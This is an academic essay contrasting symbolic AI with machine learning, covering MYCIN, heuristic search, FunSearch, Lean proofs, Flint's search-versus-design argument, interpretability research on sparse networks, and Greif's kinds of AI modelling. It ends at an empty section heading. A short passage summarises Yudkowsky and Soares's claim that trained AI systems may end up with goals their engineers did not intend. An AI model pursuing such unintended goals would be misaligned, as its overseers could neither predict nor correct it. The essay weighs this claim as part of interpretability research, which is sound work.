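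Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) changed his mind about what the missing reasons were. He had thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He now thought that people could give any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances changed, and that a useful justification should cite the shortcomings of the previous version. This makes the missing reasons harder to supply, because on the later view there is no finished set of them.

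MYCIN's conclusions still follow from its rules, but deriving a diagnosis from those rules does not show that the rules are sound. Similarly, deriving the mail filter's weights from the starting values and the training data did not show that a message was spam.

### Heuristic search

MYCIN's derivations also involved a lot of searching, since for each goal it tried every rule that might bear on it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, thought that such systems generally solve problems by searching, and they call this the heuristic search hypothesis in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). A system represents possible solutions as structures of symbols, and it generates and modifies these structures until one solves the problem. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding which possibilities to try first.

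On their definition, a problem consists of a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. Take the old puzzle of measuring exactly four litres with a five-litre jug, a three-litre jug and a tap. The test is whether the large jug holds four litres. The generator has six moves, because one can fill either jug, empty either jug, or pour either into the other. Starting with both jugs empty, a program could find this solution:

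1. Fill the large jug (5 and 0 litres).
2. Pour from it into the small jug until the small jug is full (2 and 3).
3. Empty the small jug (2 and 0).
4. Pour the two litres into the small jug (0 and 2).
5. Fill the large jug (5 and 2).
6. Pour from it into the small jug until the small jug is full (4 and 3).

There are 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences of six moves, but only 24 combinations of whole litres in the two jugs, so a program that remembers which combinations it has reached needs to explore at most 24. Chess has too many positions to search this way. *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* points out that checkmate is easy to test for, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. Chess programs instead generate many moves and estimate how promising each line of play is, using approximate measures that are often wrong. Newell and Simon conclude that, for a system with limited time, intelligence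 consists in choosing well what to do next.

Newell and Simon present the hypothesis as a generalization from experience with working programs, not as a theorem. Their definition of a problem is broad enough to cover training a network, where the test is whether the loss is low enough and the update formula generates the next set of weights. So even if symbolic AI works by search, search can't be what separates it from machine learning. Newell and Simon would probably have objected that a symbol, in their sense, has to designate something, and it isn't obvious that a single weight does.

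### Searching for a solution and searching for an algorithm

The jug program and the learning algorithm that trains a network both search, but they produce different kinds of output. The programmer who writes the jug program knows its algorithm, and the search happens as that algorithm runs forward from the puzzle to the six moves. A learning algorithm also runs forward, but its output is another algorithm.

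The line is not perfectly sharp, because the six moves are a finite list of exact steps and could count as an algorithm. But they solve only one puzzle, and someone with different jugs or a different target would generally have to search again. The distinction therefore depends on whether people run the result of a search on inputs that played no part in finding it. They do this with the mail filter's weights and with Dietterich's policies, which map observations to actions, but not with a MYCIN diagnosis, which concerns one patient.

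People had to find the algorithms that symbolic programs use to diagnose infections or play chess, and often nobody could say in advance exactly what those algorithms should do. The usual contrast, that symbolic programs search with a known algorithm while machine learning searches for an unknown one, leaves out this earlier search because it takes the symbolic program as given.

### How people found symbolic programs

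Buchberger's calendar program had an exact specification, from which a procedure derived the test for clashing appointments. Much of symbolic AI had no such specification. Derek Partridge, a computer scientist who wrote about the methods of AI research, described the work as a cycle of run, understand, debug, edit. A researcher runs a rough program, works out why it behaved as it did, decides what went wrong, changes the program and runs it again. A stricter tradition in software engineering requires a full specification first, then a program that programmers can prove correct. A weaker requirement is that people can decide, for every run, whether the result was right. A program that summarises newspaper stories doesn't meet even this requirement, because two readers may disagree about whether a summary is good.

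Newell and Simon themselves noticed that AI research resembles search. In *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, they describe it as a cycle of building and testing programs, which copies on a larger scale the generate-and-test cycle inside many of the programs. MYCIN was developed in a similar way. Clancey recalls the team's effort between 1975 and 1977 to generate and test different versions of one of the program's central structures, which organised the patient's laboratory cultures. He came to think that the team had been building new medical models, although it had thought it was copying down what experts already knew.

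Once researchers know from exploration what they want, they can sometimes write a specification and build the program properly, but the algorithm still first came from a search by people. That search differs from gradient descent in the step that Partridge calls "understand". A programmer usually changes a line because she has an idea about why the program failed, whereas gradient descent changes a weight because of a slope. One would therefore expect at least the author of a hand-written program to be able to explain it.

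Douglas Lenat's AM, a program written in the 1970s to propose interesting mathematical concepts, is a difficult case for this expectation. It began with 115 simple concepts, such as equality, and about 250 rules of thumb for extending them, and it arrived at the concept of a prime number, among others. In their paper *AM* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna use the program as their example of research that builds impressive programs without stating clearly what theory they contain. They found its techniques obscure despite its performance. In their introduction (in Partridge's 1990 reprint), they complain that the written theory sometimes doesn't match the program in detail. The program's existence then seems to support the theory, although the programmer may have designed the program quite differently, and nobody examines the theory on its own merits.

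Lenat accepted much of this. He explained that the program combined some of the rules listed separately in his thesis into single pieces of code, so it contained about 150 rules rather than the 243 that readers could count. He also said that a main source of AM's power lay beneath its mathematical rules, in how it wrote and tested tiny programs in the language Lisp. Lenat's later paper *EURISKO* traces AM's high rate of useful concepts to the close relation between Lisp and mathematics. Small changes to a Lisp program that defines a mathematical concept often produce another meaningful concept.

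If Lenat is right, the rules of thumb in his thesis only partly explained AM's success, even though he wrote both the rules and the program and could read every line of its code. He understood the rest by comparing AM with its successor, which had the much harder task of discovering new heuristics as well as mathematical concepts. This way of explaining a program is exploratory because it involves changing the conditions and seeing what happens.

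### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that searches for rules written in logic. The learner receives background knowledge along with positive and negative examples. It must return rules that, together with the background knowledge, entail all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The learner finds candidate rules by search and tests each one by deduction.

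*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) applies this to noughts and crosses with a learner called MIPlain. Its background knowledge covers which moves are legal, which boards are won, and how many "pairs" each player has. A pair is two marks of one player in a line whose third square is empty. MIPlain also receives rule templates, such as "P holds of boards A and B if Q holds of A and B, and R holds of B". It replaces P with "wins in two moves" and Q with "a move leads from A to B". For R it creates a new condition, that X has exactly two pairs on board B and O has none.

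Suppose X holds the top-left and bottom-right corners, O holds the centre and the top-right corner, and it is X's turn. Taking the bottom-left corner gives X one pair in the left column and another in the bottom row. It also blocks the only line on which O was about to win, so O has no pairs. O can stop only one of X's two threats, and X wins on the next move. A search found this rule, but a player can apply it and see why it works.

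A learner's vocabulary strongly affects how easy its rules are to use. The vocabulary of an earlier learner, MIGO, included moves and won and drawn boards, but not pairs. Its rule for the same situation amounts to choosing a move after which O cannot win immediately and X has a winning move whatever O replies. This rule is also correct and readable, but a player has to check all of O's replies to use it. With MIPlain's rule, she only has to count pairs on one board. The designers supplied the concept of a pair, so they are partly responsible for how easy the learned rule is to use.

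Ai and colleagues also tested whether such rules help people learn. Participants played a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which the squares are pieces of land on islands, and chose between two highlighted moves. Some of them saw explanations generated from the learned rules along with the training examples. When the rules were short and easy to carry out, these participants did better on new positions than those who learned without help. When the rules were too complex or offered no shortcut, the explanations made them do worse. A learned algorithm can be hard to understand even in symbolic form. The same paper describes an older case in which a learning program found decision trees for chess endgames. The trees consisted of questions about features of the board, but they were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

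### Program search with language models

FunSearch, a newer method that Google DeepMind published in December 2023, uses a trained large language model to search for short computer programs. People can read the programs, although nobody can read the model's network. People write the fixed part of a program and a scoring procedure, and leave one function open. FunSearch gives the model some of the best versions of that function so far, and the model writes a new one. The scoring procedure runs each new version, and FunSearch discards those that fail. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

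One of FunSearch's problems was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points that contain no line. Each point has n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and three different points form a line if their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. The fixed part of the program tries the points one at a time and adds each one that doesn't complete a line, and FunSearch looks for a function that sets the order. A simple function puts points without a 2 first. With three coordinates, the program then collects the eight points made of 0s and 1s and can add no more, because every other point completes a line. The largest possible cap set has nine points. For eight coordinates, FunSearch found a function that yields 512 points, while the largest previously known cap set had 496.

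Anyone can check this result by running the program and testing for lines, without knowing how the language network came to write it. In a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in the solution by reading the code, and they obtained better results by restricting the search to solutions with that symmetry. But running the function shows only that it produces a set of 512 points, not why a set of that size should exist or whether a larger one does.

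AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends the method from single functions to whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. Later that year, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and beat those results on several. All these searches depend on a scoring procedure that people can state exactly, as they can for cap sets but not for spam. In this respect they resemble Buchberger's calendar problem more than ordinary training on examples.

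### Proofs checked in Lean

Trained networks also write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and proofs exactly. The network proposes a proof, and Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from what came before. A proof that passes is a deduction in the strictest sense, but it was found by search, first in training the network and then often in trying many candidate proofs.

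When a network writes a proof in Lean, the reader can ignore the network and rely on Lean's kernel, which checks the proof. An expert has to check a proof written in ordinary mathematical language, because the network's past successes do not establish that this proof is right.

The kernel leaves people to check only whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. If someone defined prime numbers in a way that accidentally included 1, Lean could accept a valid proof about the wrong set of numbers. Clancey found a similar gap in MYCIN, where each step followed from the rules but the justification for those rules lay elsewhere.

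### What survives of the contrast

The table sorts the cases by who or what found the algorithm or proof and by whether a person who knows the notation can follow how it yields its result.

| | Readable | Too large or obscure to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | The boiler program; MYCIN's chain for one diagnosis; Karpathy's learning algorithm | AM, as Ritchie and Hanna found it |
| Found by search | The mail filter; MIPlain's rules; FunSearch's short programs; short proofs in Lean | Large trained networks; learned decision trees for chess endgames; very long machine proofs |

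The usual contrast covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells. These contain the best-known examples, so the contrast is a fair first guess about an unfamiliar system, but the other two cells contain examples too. Size and vocabulary greatly affect whether people can read an algorithm, even one they wrote themselves. The mail filter and the chess trees show the effect of size. Vocabulary matters in the other two examples: MIPlain's rule is easy to use because it mentions pairs, and a physician can understand MYCIN's chain because its rules mention steroids and meningitis.

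If every medical term in MYCIN were consistently replaced with a meaningless code, the program would still reach the same diagnoses by the same inferences. Its WHY and HOW commands would still print complete derivations, but a physician could learn almost nothing from them. The explanations were therefore useful because people had chosen symbols that already had medical meanings and had kept the chains of inference short enough to read, not because the program was deductive. Trained networks usually lack such symbols. Nobody assigns a meaning to each weight during training, so researchers have to discover any meaning the network's parts have afterwards.

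Symbolic programs are easier to correct than large networks. If MYCIN gives a bad recommendation, a physician can follow the chain of rules to the one she disagrees with, and a programmer can change it. Programmers usually can't correct a large network by finding one bad weight. This advantage is smaller than early programmers hoped. They thought of rules as modules they could change independently, but Clancey reports that MYCIN's developers came to see the rule base as a whole that they had to design and maintain together. Changing one rule could affect the order of questions or the role of other rules, so the developers still had to run the program to find out what the change had done.

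## Whether systems found by search lack an explanation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He thought its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which a programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

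Turing described what the teacher would know, but left open whether someone who looked inside the machine would find anything simple. Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020), an essay posted to an online forum on AI safety, makes the stronger claim that search usually produces systems for which no simple and accurate account exists.

### Flint's argument

Flint calls a story about an artifact helpful if it is simple, meaning that people can easily grasp it, and accurate, meaning that relying on it does not lead to harm or surprise. For example, programmers think of a database as rows in tables, which is a helpful story although it leaves out where the computer stores each bit. An artifact together with a helpful story is an abstraction layer. A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer made of parts that are themselves comprehensible, joined with only a limited amount of extra work.

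A car is comprehensible in this sense because its engine has a helpful story, and so do the engine's parts. A network that tells cats from dogs is an abstraction layer, since "give it a picture and it returns a label" is simple and accurate enough for someone who only wants to use it. But nobody knows how to divide the network into parts that have helpful stories of their own, so the network isn't comprehensible.

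The argument has four premises:

1. Designers produce an artifact and its helpful story together. They alternate between construction, in which they put pieces together, and factorization, in which they rearrange the result into parts that they can describe briefly.
2. Search, including the training of a network, constructs and evaluates but does not factorize.
3. Most artifacts that score well are unwieldy, so a search that selects only for the score will almost always end with an unwieldy one.
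4. To trust a sophisticated artifact beyond the cases they have tested, people need to understand how it works.

It follows that search produces artifacts that work but that people cannot trust in this way. Flint supports the third premise by pointing out that most valid Python programs are a hopeless tangle. He expects the next step of training would very probably lead away from comprehensible networks even if training began with one. He supports the fourth premise with the example of the American aviation regulator, which approves a new aircraft based on tests and the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works.

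### The sorting example

Flint imagines needing a program that sorts whole numbers, without knowing any of the standard methods, when a single wrong output would kill many living beings. He could write the program himself or train a network. The task is unusually well suited to training because "sorted" has an exact meaning, a computer can generate unlimited examples, and he knows precisely which inputs are possible. He would still be very uncomfortable relying on the network, even if it passed every test, because the tests can only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size.

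Even if we count only lists of ten numbers from 0 to 99, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible lists, so a million tests cover one in a hundred trillion.

A hand-written program might sort a list of numbers by taking them one at a time and inserting each in its proper place among those already sorted. The first number on its own is in order. If the first k numbers are in order, inserting the next one leaves the first k + 1 in order. The whole list therefore ends up sorted, however long it is. This argument relies on one part of the program, the insertion step, working correctly, which a programmer can check separately.

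To trust the network in the same way, Flint would have to work out what each layer does, write down fragments of an algorithm, fit them together, and decide whether the resulting algorithm sorts correctly.

One commenter objected that the example depends on a single error being fatal. If a person did the sorting, the commenter argued, everyone would say that the system needed redesigning so that one mistake could not kill anyone. The commenter would choose the network over a person if future inputs resembled the tests. The essay's author conceded that the requirement was unrealistic, but maintained that advanced AI systems should satisfy some conditions at every step.

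The objection limits the argument without refuting it. Testing can give good evidence of how often a mail filter makes mistakes on ordinary mail, and its owner needs little more. It gives much weaker evidence when inputs change or when rare errors have serious consequences.

### Trust without a story

The fourth premise is too strong. Another commenter pointed out that people can rely on a sorting program that has a formal proof of correctness even if they can't understand the program. In some cases, tests alone can even supply the proof.

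Suppose a program consists of a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if the larger comes first. To sort three numbers, such a program can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The zero-one principle states that if such a program sorts every list of 0s and 1s, it sorts every list of numbers. To see why, suppose the program leaves some larger number x in front of a smaller number y. If we replace every number greater than y in the original list with 1 and every other number with 0, the program will leave a 1 in front of a 0, so it fails on a list of 0s and 1s.

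There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists of ten 0s and 1s. A computer could therefore find such a program by random trial and prove with 1,024 tests that it sorts any ten numbers, even if nobody could say what any particular step was for. People need a reason to think that the results of the tested cases also hold for the untested ones. An account of the parts or a theorem about the class of candidates can provide that reason.

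The zero-one principle has no counterpart for neural networks in general. Without a definition of spam, no one can prove that a filter catches all of it. A story about how the filter decides would at least let people judge whether its method was sensible, so Flint's premise is more plausible in such cases than in his own example.

### Whether design supplies the story

Premise 1 describes good design, but much software is not well designed. Flint compares code that programmers have extended without reorganising to a house in which electricians keep adding cables and never remove the old ones. Programmers who inherit such code work by trial and error. In reply to a comment, Flint claimed only that design at its best can produce comprehensible artifacts, while machine learning cannot. Even a celebrated hand-written program can fall well short of that best case. Critics of Lenat's AM, for example,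 found its techniques obscure.

An explanation can also be missing because the observer lacks documentation or background knowledge. One commenter imagined sending a pile of smartphones to Isaac Newton. Although the phones were designed, Newton would learn little from them without their documentation and a knowledge of earlier devices. The essay's author agreed that understanding an artifact depends on both the artifact and its documentation. Similarly, MYCIN's rule about tetracycline had a good reason behind it, but the program contained no record of that reason.

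Even a designer's own explanation of a system can be wrong. Flint spent about five hours writing a small tool for managing cloud projects, and every ten minutes he noted what he was doing. When the cloud service returned an error code that usually means "access forbidden", he spent some time changing how his program logged in. He then found by experiment that the service also returned this code for projects that didn't exist yet.

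He reports that the work felt like following familiar recipes and hardly like search. This is weak evidence that design is not search, because he was observing himself on an easy project with his own theory in mind, and he allows that he might have been searching unconsciously. His reply to a commenter who raised the role of testing in design is more persuasive. He says that when his code fails a test, he usually learns about a general kind of failure and updates both the code and the story, whereas a gradient step changes only the weights.

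### Systems with designed and searched parts

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, was partly written by people and partly found by training. People programmed in the rules of each game and a procedure for looking ahead through possible moves. Training found the weights of the network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. In its successor, MuZero, the information the program needed about the effects of moves also came from training.

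In a discussion of search and design, one participant asked whether every trained network counts as a hybrid of the two, since people write its learning algorithm. Another agreed that it does and said that, as far as anyone knows, only biological evolution is search at every level. If so, it makes more sense to apply the terms "search" and "design" to parts of a system than to whole systems.

Knowing which behavior comes from hand-written code and which from learned weights helps in deciding what to trust. AlphaZero never plays an illegal move, because hand-written code removes illegal moves whatever the weights are, and people can establish this without understanding the network. Whether it will play well in an unfamiliar position depends on the weights, and the evidence that it will comes mainly from its games.

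### Whether search has to produce a tangle

The third premise depends on search finding artifacts that resemble most of the candidates. That would be a safe assumption if search picked a high-scoring artifact at random, but learning algorithms have biases. For example, the mail filter that training finds depends on the starting weights. The proportion of unwieldy networks among all good ones is therefore not enough to determine how often training finds them.

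Evolution is a search that produced parts people can recognise. One commenter said that if he knew only that animals consisted of trillions of microscopic machines and came from a search, he would expect to understand nothing on opening one up. Instead he would find a tube for food with organs attached, bones for support, and muscles that pull on them. Another commenter pointed out that living things are highly modular and expected trained networks to be fairly modular too. The essay's author replied to the second commenter that division into parts is not enough, and that biologists still don't fully understand trees after centuries of study because the parts come without stories. The reply is fair, but in making it the author concedes that a search for performance alone can produce some of the structure that makes stories possible.

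The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives another reason for doubt, which Flint discusses at length. Many models usually fit a finite dataset with almost the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. Her group developed methods that search for the best short list of if-then rules. Such a search has to consider only readable candidates and select among them for accuracy, as MIPlain did in noughts and crosses.

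Flint admires this work but thinks it covers only artifacts that people can understand just by looking at them, like a hammer. He would also accept something like a 3D printer, which is hard to understand that way but easy with a good manual. Short rule lists also don't help much with pictures. In Rudin's proposal for images, people can inspect how the later layers compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, but the early layers are ordinary and remain opaque.

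### Finding a story along with the artifact

Training could also score a network on how well a simple explanation fits it. Wu and colleagues did something close to this when they trained networks for medical diagnosis to be easy for a small decision tree to imitate. Flint found the result disappointing. The method makes the network's outputs resemble those of a tree but doesn't constrain its internal workings. In one task the tree agreed with the network on about 85 to 90 per cent of test cases, and it does not help explain the others.

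A commenter on the essay argued more generally that a designed artifact works because its designer used a story to decide how to build it, whereas an artifact found by search works because it passed an evaluation. Even if a search looks for an artifact and a helpful story together, the artifact still works because of the evaluation, so the commenter worried that the story may be no safer to rely on than one made up afterwards.

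The essay answers that an air conditioner doesn't work because of its manual either, and that someone may even have written the manual after the machine was built. The manual only has to describe how the machine really works. The essay is right that an explanation doesn't have to play a part in building the thing it explains. Biologists explain the heart correctly, although no one used their explanation to make it.

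But the commenter's point still holds as a claim about evidence. A designer who builds from a false story usually finds out, because the artifact fails. A search that rewards stories for seeming right to people has no such check, and will favour convincing stories whether or not they are true. The author accepted this much, and concluded that a search over pairs of artifacts and stories would provide no basis for telling which stories were faithful.

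### Networks with few connections

One way around this difficulty is to train the network to have a property that makes true explanations easier to find, without rewarding any particular explanation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language systems, on Python code. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

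The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text in a program with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of components that could do the task with all others fixed at their average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later component, an attention head, uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

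Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the network to close a nested list with too few brackets. The network made this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability. This is the kind of knowledge beyond the tested cases that Flint wanted, although here people learned from it where not to trust the network.

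Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of the same ability. The researchers do not expect to build leading systems this way, and they had difficulty keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day of work for each.

### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

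Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the method on networks trained on simple stories and also found that sparse networks usually had smaller circuits. But he could also find circuits for tasks that the networks did not do. In one test, the desired next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, which makes no sense in English. A circuit of about 30 components predicted the desired word more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 components.

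Another test used sentences with two names, in which the final pronoun should refer to the first person. The sentences used to find the circuit always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the sex of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both people are the same sex. The complete network was right about 81 per cent of the time on such sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second rule alone. Yet many of the circuits were almost always wrong on them. The examples used in the search fit two rules, as the five labelled messages did for the mail filter, and the search often found a circuit that followed a rule the network wasn't using.

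Drori blames the method of finding circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training. He switched components off by setting them to zero, whereas the OpenAI researchers set them to their average values. He suspects that using averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. His results are therefore stronger evidence against using circuit size to measure understanding than against the account of the brackets, which correctly predicted errors in the complete network.

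### Cheaper and larger attempts

Forcing most neurons to be inactive seems to have a smaller downside than removing connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small network on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer of one type to be active at a time. To test whether the neurons were readable, they had a language model describe what activated a neuron, then pick out new examples using only that description. The model was right 87 per cent of the time for the sparse network and 61 per cent for a dense network with the same loss, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The sparse network needed eight times as many neurons in those layers as the dense one.

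Korznikov and colleagues also found that 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something. They found this circuit by setting all other neurons to zero, so it is open to the same doubts as Drori's. But removing the 11 neurons reduced the probability of "eat" to a fifth of the original, which is evidence that the complete network relies on them.

Single weights are harder to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and had a language model describe the passages where this changed the network's predictions. They counted a description only if it also held reliably for new text. By this standard, only 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI network and about 10 per cent in another sparse network had a short description,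 compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense networks. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Removing connections from a network does not necessarily simplify its computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from image networks left the remaining weights in more distinct groups but made the circuits larger.

The start-up Guide Labs has tried to make a much larger network readable. Its announcement *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a language network with 8 billion weights that performs about as well as networks trained on two to seven times as much data. According to *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, a narrow layer near the end expresses the network's internal state in terms of concepts, and only what passes through this layer can affect the output. The company later claimed in *Scaling Inherently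 Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that ability and readability improve together as networks grow. These results all come from the company itself, but if they hold up, making a network readable need not reduce its performance.

A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises the objection that training the layer to match labelled concepts could make the network look readable even if those concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The layout answers part of this objection, since the numbers in the concept layer do determine the output. But it does not ensure that a number labelled "medicine" carries information about medicine and nothing else, or show how the many earlier layers produced that number. Training rewarded the network for matching the labels, which does not prove that they are accurate, so people need to test a label by changing its number and checking whether the output changes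 as expected.

### "Grown, not built"

In 2025 and 2026, people often expressed the contrast between search and design by saying that AI systems are grown, not built. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, credited the saying to his co-founder Chris Olah in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared training to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, where people set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that results. He used this to argue for more research into what happens inside networks. OpenAI's blog post on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* makes the same point: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

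In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted", Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers understand the process that produces an AI system but not the system itself. They conclude that engineers therefore cannot make sure that the system will have the goals they intended.

The saying is accurate about where the weights come from. Nobody chose them one by one, so the developers may not know what a particular weight does. It is less accurate about the rest of the system, because developers choose the layout, the data and the loss, and write the software around the network. They can also train a network in ways that make it easier to understand, as the OpenAI researchers did by setting most of the weights to zero. Adebayo (2024) goes further in *Interpretable Intelligence*, saying that his company, Guide Labs, engineers its models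 "from the ground up" to be understandable, although it too finds their weights by training.

A network that was grown through training can still have an explanation. The bracket-counting network was grown this way, and people worked out its method well enough to predict its mistakes. The fact that training produced the weights is therefore not enough to support Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, which also depends on the claim that people will not learn enough about much larger networks in time, by reading or testing them, to know what those networks will do in untried situations. One readable circuit in a small network is little evidence against that claim.

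## Learning systems as models of minds and of nature

Scientists also use trained networks and symbolic programs to explain other things. A psychologist may train a network to read words aloud in order to learn how people read, and a medical researcher may train one on patients' records to learn about disease. The program is then an explanatory model, and the thing it stands in for is its target. Whether people use such a model deductively or to explore depends much more on what they already know about the target than on whether the program contains rules or weights.

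### Theory-guided and exploratory models

A theory-guided model applies an existing theory, as when a program calculates a comet's path from Newton's laws. People build and vary an exploratory model without an established theory of the target, hoping to find concepts and hypotheses from which a theory could start.

Greif's *Exploring Minds* (2019) builds on a related distinction, drawn by the philosopher Mary Hesse in 1966, between formal and material analogies. Two things have a formal analogy if the same formal theory describes both, even if they look nothing alike. Mathieu's equation, for example, applies both to an elliptical membrane and to a balancing acrobat, but nobody could predict the acrobat's movements by watching the membrane. A material analogy consists of observable similarities that let people make predictions before they have a theory.

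Hesse's example of a material analogy is the comparison of light with sound. Physicists knew some ways in which the two were alike (positive analogies) and some in which they differed (negative analogies). They didn't know whether light, like sound, needed a medium to travel through, so this was a neutral analogy that they could investigate. They supposed that a medium called the ether carried light as air carries sound, and they used what they knew about air to derive predictions, which experiments did not confirm.

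Hesse treated formal analogies as theory-guided and material ones as pre-theoretic. Greif separates the two distinctions. A model can resemble its target and only illustrate an established theory, and it can share an abstract structure with a target that nobody has a theory of yet.

Philosophers and historians have also described exploration in experiments. Friedrich Steinle, whose examples include Faraday, defines exploratory experimentation by its wide and systematic variation of conditions. The experimenter wants to find out which conditions affect a phenomenon and to develop concepts that organize the results. She uses preliminary ideas about what might matter to decide what to vary. Feest and Devezer (2025) draw on this tradition to argue that exploratory research is more than research that doesn't test a hypothesis.

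Peter Asaro makes a similar division among computer simulations. An analytic simulation solves the equations of an existing theory, while a synthetic simulation produces something that resembles the phenomenon, which people then observe to find hypotheses. Greif, following the philosopher Axel Gelfert, notes that variation may be too easy when exploring on a computer. A chemist can only mix substances that exist, but a programmer can set any parameter to any value, so she needs some reason to try one range of values rather than another.

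*The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Zednik and Boelsen, 2020) lists four functions of exploration from Gelfert's work. An exploratory model that is not true of its target can still give researchers a starting point, prove that something can be done in principle, offer a potential explanation, or help them judge whether their target is suitable.

### Greif's four kinds of AI modelling

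Greif combines the two distinctions to sort the ways in which researchers have used AI programs as models of thinking.

Behavioural simulations imitate people's observable behaviour, regardless of how people produce it. Greif's example is Turing's imitation game from 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell whether one is a machine. Greif classes the game as material, because the machine has to resemble a person in conversation, and as theory-guided, because it demonstrates the scope of Turing's theory of computation.

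Models of general intelligence are meant to show how any intelligent system could solve a problem, whether or not people solve it that way. Greif's examples include the Logic Theory Machine, an early program that proved theorems, and deep networks that recognise images. A partial match in abstract structure connects these models with human thought. The approach doesn't require a definition of intelligence in advance, because the collection of models is supposed to supply one.

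Researchers use material models of cognitive processes to develop a theory of how people or animals think. In the neuroscientist David Marr's account of vision, for example, the brain turns the image on the retina into a sketch of edges and surfaces, then adds their orientation and apparent motion, and finally represents objects in three dimensions. Connectionists likewise study the mind through artificial neural networks, whose units and weights stand for nerve cells and their connections. Such models contain many neutral analogies. Greif notes that neurobiologists have since refuted many of Marr's assumptions, which turned the analogies based on them into negative ones.

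The fourth kind equates cognition with computation. Under Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, a system that manipulates meaningful symbols according to rules has everything intelligence requires. A theory of computation then also serves as the theory of thought, so the analogy is formal and the theory comes first.

| | Theory-guided | Without a prior theory |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Turing's imitation game | Marr's stages of vision; connectionist networks as models of the nervous system |
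| Formal | The physical symbol system hypothesis | The Logic Theory Machine; deep networks for recognising images |

As the right-hand column shows, this classification cuts across the line between symbolic AI and neural networks. A theorem prover shares a cell with image networks, and Marr's hand-designed stages share one with connectionism. The imitation game allows any kind of machine. Only the physical symbol system hypothesis belongs to symbolic AI by definition. The same people could also work in several cells. Greif gives Turing, Newell and Simon as examples, and he places one volume of a famous 1986 work on neural networks under general intelligence and the other under human cognition.

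Some placements are less convincing than others. The theory behind the imitation game is about computation, and Turing offered no theory of conversation or thought. If "theory-guided" means guided by a theory of the target, the game belongs on the right. The case for calling image networks a theory of general intelligence is also weak, since almost any collection of programs shares some structure. These doubts affect the labels more than Greif's main point that how and why people use a program as a model doesn't follow from how it works inside.

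Greif also suggests that strong symbolic AI may have been scientifically sterile because it imposed one theory on thought and opened up no new phenomena to study. Yet that theory had exploratory origins. Turing arrived at his abstract machines through a material analogy, in Hesse's sense, with how human clerks do arithmetic.

### Theory first or training first

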